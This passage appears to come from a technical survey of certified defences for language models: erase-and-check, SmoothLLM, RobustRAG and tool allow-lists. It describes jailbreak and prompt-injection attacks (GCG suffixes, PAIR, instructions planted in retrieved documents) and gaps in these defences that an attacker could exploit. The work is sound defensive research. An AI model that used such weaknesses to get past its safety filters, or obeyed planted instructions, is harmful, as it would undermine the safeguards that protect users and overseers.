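Other work estimates the probability of harmful behaviour in complete answers, where the randomness comes from sampling the model's words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling from an unsafe version of the model, made by shifting its activations. Yang, Mittal and colleagues report that this reduced the number of samples needed 10- to 20-fold for harmful answers with probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They go further by retraining the model's weights to make the failure more likely, while limiting how far the new model departs from the original. They tested more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events in their simplest test, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as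 plain sampling, with training included. On the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

The method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explores complete texts through small random changes. In the same comparison, it found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. The method from *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a second model. It is similar to splitting and repeatedly moves samples to partly written answers that look more likely to end in failure.

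The retraining method needs a signal that points towards the failure. For an agent that might delete a database, Yang, Mittal and colleagues suggest raising the probability of a delete command. But an agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, and this signal would not make overwriting more likely. Methods that extrapolate from activations have a similar weakness if a failure depends on a mechanism that is inactive on every sampled input.

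Extrapolation from activations has one theoretical advantage, which is that it doesn't have to find a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would fail here, but treating the 256 output bits as random gives a good estimate of the chosen output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops sample-free estimates of this kind and proves results about them, but for networks with random weights, not trained ones.

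### Random failures and deliberate attacks

An estimate can show that a proved bound is loose when both concern the same probability. For the heating controller with random disturbances, the tighter of the two barrier-function bounds on the chance of failure within 10,000 steps was 31%. The calculated failure rate was 0.002%, so 10,000 simulated runs would have about an 80% chance of showing no failures. If none failed, the rule of three would put the simulated system's failure rate below 0.03% at 95% confidence, about a thousandth of the tighter bound.

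A worst-case bound on a classifier differs from a failure rate because one bad input in the ball is enough to make the network vulnerable. Suppose the margin for a CIFAR-10 image changes by w for each unit of change in any of the 3,072 colour values. An attacker who can change every value by ε can lower the margin by 3,072wε. Independent, uniformly distributed changes between −ε and ε mostly cancel, and their total effect has a standard deviation of only 32wε. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 357wε is enough to keep random failures below one in a billion. An operator who faces only this kind of noise therefore needs a far smaller margin than one who must stop an attacker.

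If the margin is 1,536wε, random changes cause a failure with a probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁶, but an attacker can cause one with half the permitted change. When Webb and colleagues compared their estimates with certificates for a digit classifier, they treated probabilities below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ as zero, so their method would return zero for this vulnerable image. The share of images with an estimate of zero was therefore an upper bound on the robust share, while the certified share was a lower bound. Their method also produced estimates at radii where the certification program ran out of memory. But Webb and colleagues say their method may be unsuitable when a capable adversary chooses the inputs, because the counterexamples may occupy too small a region for random sampling to find.

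An attacker can also exploit a low failure rate by trying repeatedly, because the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts, just as a controller's risk of failure grows with the number of steps. To limit this risk, an operator has to consider both how many attempts an attacker can make and the highest elicitation probability among the queries the attacker could find.

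## Judging certificates for language models

The estimates of elicitation probability describe existing queries, but an attacker can write new ones. A certificate for a language model therefore has to cover every attack in a stated set, as a certificate for images does. Most of the work concerns jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them when it reads the text for a user.

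### What replaces the norm ball

A ball of small changes suits images because a slight change in brightness leaves the content intact. Text has no equivalent small change, because an attacker either replaces a token or leaves it alone. A verifier could draw a ball around the list of numbers that the model uses to represent each token, but a small ball usually contains no other token, so the proof would cover only the original text. Limiting the number of changed words doesn't preserve meaning either, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence.

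Attacks on text also don't have to be small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that a user who wants to get past a model's refusals doesn't need to hide the change from people. The added text can be longer than the request.

Certificates for language models cover attacks that change, insert or delete up to a fixed number of tokens or characters, or that corrupt up to a fixed number of documents. There are far too many possible attacks to test individually, so a proof has to cover them all at once. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, for example, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

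### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues found a simple way to do this for jailbreaks that add text to a harmful request. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. To guard against added suffixes of up to d tokens, it runs the filter on the whole prompt and on each version with the last 1 to d tokens removed. It flags the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

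If an attacker adds a suffix a of at most d tokens to a request P, one of the shortened versions is P itself. Erase-and-check therefore flags P + a whenever the filter flags P. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, this gives

detection rate of erase-and-check on P + a ≥ detection rate of the filter on P.

The certified accuracy is thus the filter's ordinary accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. It doesn't depend on d or on how the attacker found the suffix. It was 92% on 520 harmful requests when the filter was Llama 2, an open language model, and 100% on 120 requests when the filter was DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. By the rule of three, DistilBERT could still miss up to about 2.5% of new requests from the same source.

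The certificate makes a large difference on these prompts. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the small filter without erasing anything, 20-token suffixes reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero. A faster version of the erasing method, which checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, still caught more than 90% of the attacks. This version has no certificate, and an attacker who knew about the erasing might do better, because the attack targeted only the filter.

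The number of filter checks depends on where the attacker may add text. If the attacker may insert one block anywhere in the prompt, the method has to try erasing every possible block, and if the added tokens may be scattered, it has to try every possible combination of tokens. The table gives the number of checks for prompts of two lengths, which include the attacker's tokens.

| Attack covered | 100-token prompt | 1,000-token prompt |
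|---|---|---|
| Suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 | 21 |
| One inserted block of up to 20 tokens | 1,811 | 19,811 |
| Up to 3 scattered tokens | 166,751 | 167 million |
| Up to 6 scattered tokens | 1.3 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

At 1,000 checks per second, covering three scattered tokens in a 100-token prompt would take almost three minutes, and covering six would take about 15 days. Kumar and colleagues covered six in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, but their harmless test prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. They know of no existing attack that scatters its tokens, so most operators could settle for covering a suffix or a single block.

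The certificate limits missed attacks but not false alarms, so a filter that flags everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%. Each extra check also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt. The union bound guarantees a false-alarm rate below 1% over 166,751 checks only if the filter's false-alarm rate per check is below 6 × 10⁻⁸.

Some false alarms follow from the certificate itself. Suppose the filter flags the request "Explain how to build a bomb". Adding the word "shelter" at the end makes the request harmless, but the certificate treats any added word as a possible attack, so erase-and-check must flag the longer request too. A better filter could avoid this only by missing the original request.

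When set to defend against suffixes, erase-and-check rarely raised false alarms, accepting 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the small filter. But these prompts were easy. ChatGPT wrote them when asked for safe and useful prompts, and they include requests such as describing the life of Marie Curie. Most were also so short that erasing 20 tokens would leave nothing. The false-alarm rate for prompts of several hundred tokens is unknown. The small filter was tested on 120 prompts, so its two false alarms are compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

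Kumar and colleagues leave false alarms uncertified because users have no reason to make their own harmless prompts look harmful. This is reasonable when the user is the only attacker. But someone who plants text in a web page may want an assistant to refuse to summarise it, and a few harmful-looking words would be enough.

The certificate also assumes that the attack contains the original request word for word. It does not cover attacks that paraphrase the request or surround it with several hundred tokens of role-play. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that alter the request itself to future work.

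### Voting over randomly altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to jailbreaks. The defence makes N copies of a prompt, replaces a random share q of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judging program labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the defence returns one of the answers with the majority label, counting a tie as no jailbreak.

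The main target is GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to find a suffix, often a nonsensical one, that makes it comply. These suffixes are fragile, and changing a tenth of their characters usually makes them fail. The certificate turns this observation into an assumption. A suffix is k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change. Let α be the probability that one altered copy produces no jailbreak. Under the assumption, α is essentially the probability that at least k of the randomly chosen characters lie in the suffix, and the defence succeeds with probability

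Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2, rounded up, to t = N.

Unlike the smoothing proof for images, which holds for every network, this formula holds only for attacks that satisfy the assumption, so someone has to test that assumption on real attacks.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, did so on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models with seven billion parameters each. They used GCG and PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. The success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with k characters replaced, they fitted the curve

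success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The strict assumption is therefore false for these attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace it with a weaker one, that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k suffix characters change. The bound on α becomes

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k suffix characters change).

In their worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, the last 100 of which are the suffix, and q is 10%. They accept ε = 0.05, and the curve falls below 5% at k = 6. Ten suffix characters change on average, and at least six change with probability 97.8%, so α is at least 0.929. Kumarappan and Mehrotra want a success rate of at least 95% and suggest that ten copies are typically enough. The formula gives 99.5% with two copies and 99.998% with ten.

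These high figures depend on treating the copies as independent trials with the same ε for every attack, but the fitted curve averages over many attacks. If 5% of suffixes survived any alteration and the rest always failed, the average would still be 5%, but the defence would fail on 5% of attacks however many copies it used.

Measurements by Robey and colleagues suggest that this problem is real. With two copies, an attack succeeds only if both produce a jailbreak. Their prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including a suffix of 95. At that length, the later certificate with k = 6 and ε = 0.05 limits attack success to 0.6%, but they measured 3.1%. This does not conclusively refute the certificate, because the two papers used different sets of attacks and may have judged answers differently. However, a measured rate five times the certified limit is hard to explain if the copies fail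 independently. Some of the measured successes may also be judging errors, since Robey and colleagues found that several judging programs count it as a jailbreak when the model replies that the question makes no sense.

With more than six copies, random replacement reduced GCG's measured success rate from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both models.

The share of altered characters, q, also matters. Robey and colleagues consider the loss of ordinary performance manageable up to q = 5%, though even at that level, with 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. If q is 5% in the worked example, the chance that at least six suffix characters change falls from 97.8% to 38%, and the guaranteed success rate with ten copies falls from 99.998% to 27%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's tighter bound, which also uses the fitted curve for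 smaller changes, still gives 99.998%. At this setting, the gap between the two guarantees comes entirely from that curve, which was fitted to known attacks.

Robey and colleagues restored ordinary performance on one benchmark with a variant that answers the original prompt if at least one altered copy produces no jailbreak. The certificate doesn't apply to this variant, because a harmless answer to an altered copy doesn't guarantee a harmless answer to the original prompt.

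The formula gives much the same result for longer prompts, since about a tenth of the suffix still changes when q is 10%. In practice, though, the model has to work from a long document in which a tenth of the characters are wrong. The bound itself fails for a short suffix. If the suffix in the worked example had only 20 characters and the same k, the chance of changing at least six characters would be below 1%.

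PAIR fits the certificate poorly because it rewrites the whole request rather than adding a separate suffix. The defence roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR's success rate falls more slowly than GCG's and levels off at a higher value. If it levels off above the chosen ε, no value of k satisfies the assumption.

Both papers leave open how well the defence works against an attacker who adapts to it. Robey and colleagues attacked a simplified version that gradients can pass through, and found the resulting suffixes no stronger than ordinary ones. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt their suffix to the altered copies. The assumption describes the attacks that researchers have found so far, but an attacker could look for exceptions by searching for suffixes that survive random changes.

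### Isolating retrieved documents

A defence against prompt injection can use the fact that untrusted text often arrives in separate documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. The model normally reads all the passages together, so one corrupted passage can control the whole answer.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. For example, an attacker might insert one passage into the ten the system retrieves, displacing the lowest-ranked honest one. If the leading answer is at least two votes ahead among the nine honest passages, the attacker's single vote cannot change the result.

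Free text is harder to combine, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword. It keeps the keywords whose counts are above a threshold and asks the model to answer the question from those alone. The threshold is the smaller of 3 and a fifth of the number of answers, excluding those where the model said it didn't know.

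If all ten passages produce an answer, the threshold is 2. Keywords that appear in at least two honest answers always stay, because the attacker cannot remove them. A false keyword that appears in no honest answer never reaches the threshold, because the attacker can add only one count. The attacker controls only the keywords that appear in exactly one honest answer. The certification program runs the model on every combination of these and records the worst result. Xiang and colleagues prove that this result is a lower bound on answer quality, even against an attacker who knows the defence and can write anything in the corrupted passage.

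The proof requires the threshold to be higher than the number of corrupted passages. If only four honest passages produce an answer and one passage is corrupted, the threshold is 1, so the attacker's keyword passes it. The published certification procedure considers only keywords from honest answers, so an implementation needs a separate check for this case.

The other version combines the answers one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities that the model gives when reading each passage. A single passage can reduce one token's lead over another by at most 1, so it cannot reverse a larger lead.

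Xiang and colleagues tested both versions on 100 questions about recent news, with one corrupted passage in ten. They used two published attacks, one that plants an instruction in the passage and one that plants false information.

| Model and method | No attack | Certified | Planted instruction | Planted false information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, undefended | 69% | none | 5% | 16% |
| Mistral, keywords | 71% | 38% | 72% | 72% |
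| Mistral, token by token | 62% | 37% | 57% | 56% |
| Llama 2, undefended | 61% | none | 1% | 9% |
| Llama 2, keywords | 64% | 34% | 64% | 64% |
| Llama 2, token by token | 61% | 31% | 59% | 60% |

Certified accuracy was 19 to 34 points lower than attacked accuracy. On a second set of 100 questions, certified accuracy was 26–36% and attacked accuracy was 51–65%. With so few questions, each figure has a sampling error of up to about ten points either way.

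For the keyword method, much of the gap may be due to weak attacks. When a correctly answered question fails certification, the program has either found a set of keywords that leads to a wrong answer or stopped because there were too many combinations to try. In the first case, an attacker could succeed by writing a passage that makes the model mention those keywords. Neither attack was designed to do this, because both predate the defence. Running the model on passages written to produce those keywords would show how many of the questions are vulnerable.

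RobustRAG's certificate holds up better at realistic lengths than the other two because the proof allows the corrupted passage to have any length. The certificate depends on how many passages contain the answer and how many the attacker controls. Certified accuracy falls as more passages are corrupted and reaches zero at five of ten. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control many of the top results of a trusted search engine, but they did not measure how often this happens. If a system splits long pages into several passages, a single malicious page may supply three or four of the ten. Grouping passages by source would prevent this but leave fewer votes.

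The defence is fast enough to be practical, taking 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval. However, a system using it cannot answer questions that require combining facts from different passages unless it first splits those questions into simpler ones.

The certificates for longer texts are weaker. For short biographies, another language model scores each possible answer from 0 to 100, and the lowest score is the certified one. The guarantee therefore covers only that model's ratings. For one method, there were often too many possible answers to score them all, so Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100, which gives an estimate instead of a lower bound.

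### Agents that use tools

RobustRAG certifies the text of an answer, but a successful prompt injection can do other damage if the model is an agent that can send emails, run programs or change files. If the model can use such tools while it reads a corrupted passage separately from the others, the damage happens before the answers are combined. Isolation therefore protects an agent only if the model has no tools while it reads untrusted text. Even then, the certificate would have to cover the action the agent takes afterwards.

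A more general bound comes from Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*. It applies to a system that makes a single deterministic decision, such as a language model that picks the better of two answers. Let R be the expected probability that the decision stays the same under small changes to the input, and let V be the system's vulnerability to attacks of this localised kind. Maloyan proves that

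V ≤ 1 − R.

If R is 0.95, for example, V is at most 5%. V is at least as high as the success rate of any particular attack, so measuring that rate gives an upper bound on R, but the certificate requires a lower bound. For attacks that are not localised, Maloyan provides only a model fitted to data.

Maloyan's results for agents are also measurements, not certificates. In 847 test scenarios for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools, a set of defences reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4%. This is a large improvement, but if an agent read ten malicious documents and each had an independent 12.4% chance of success, at least one would still succeed 73% of the time.

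Such results are hard to compare across papers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that studies of prompt injection use different agents, attacks and definitions of success. It concludes that these studies show a partial reduction in risk but no general solution. As with image classifiers, the reported rates depend on whether the attacker adapts to the defence.

One of Maloyan's defences restricts which tools an agent can use and does not rely on the model to recognise an attack. It compares every tool call with a list of tools permitted for the session and uses a cryptographic signature to detect tampering. The check adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per call. If the checking code is correct and the agent cannot bypass it, no text the agent reads can make it call a tool that is not on the list, such as a payment tool. The agent can still misuse a permitted tool,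 for instance by emailing a confidential file to the wrong person.
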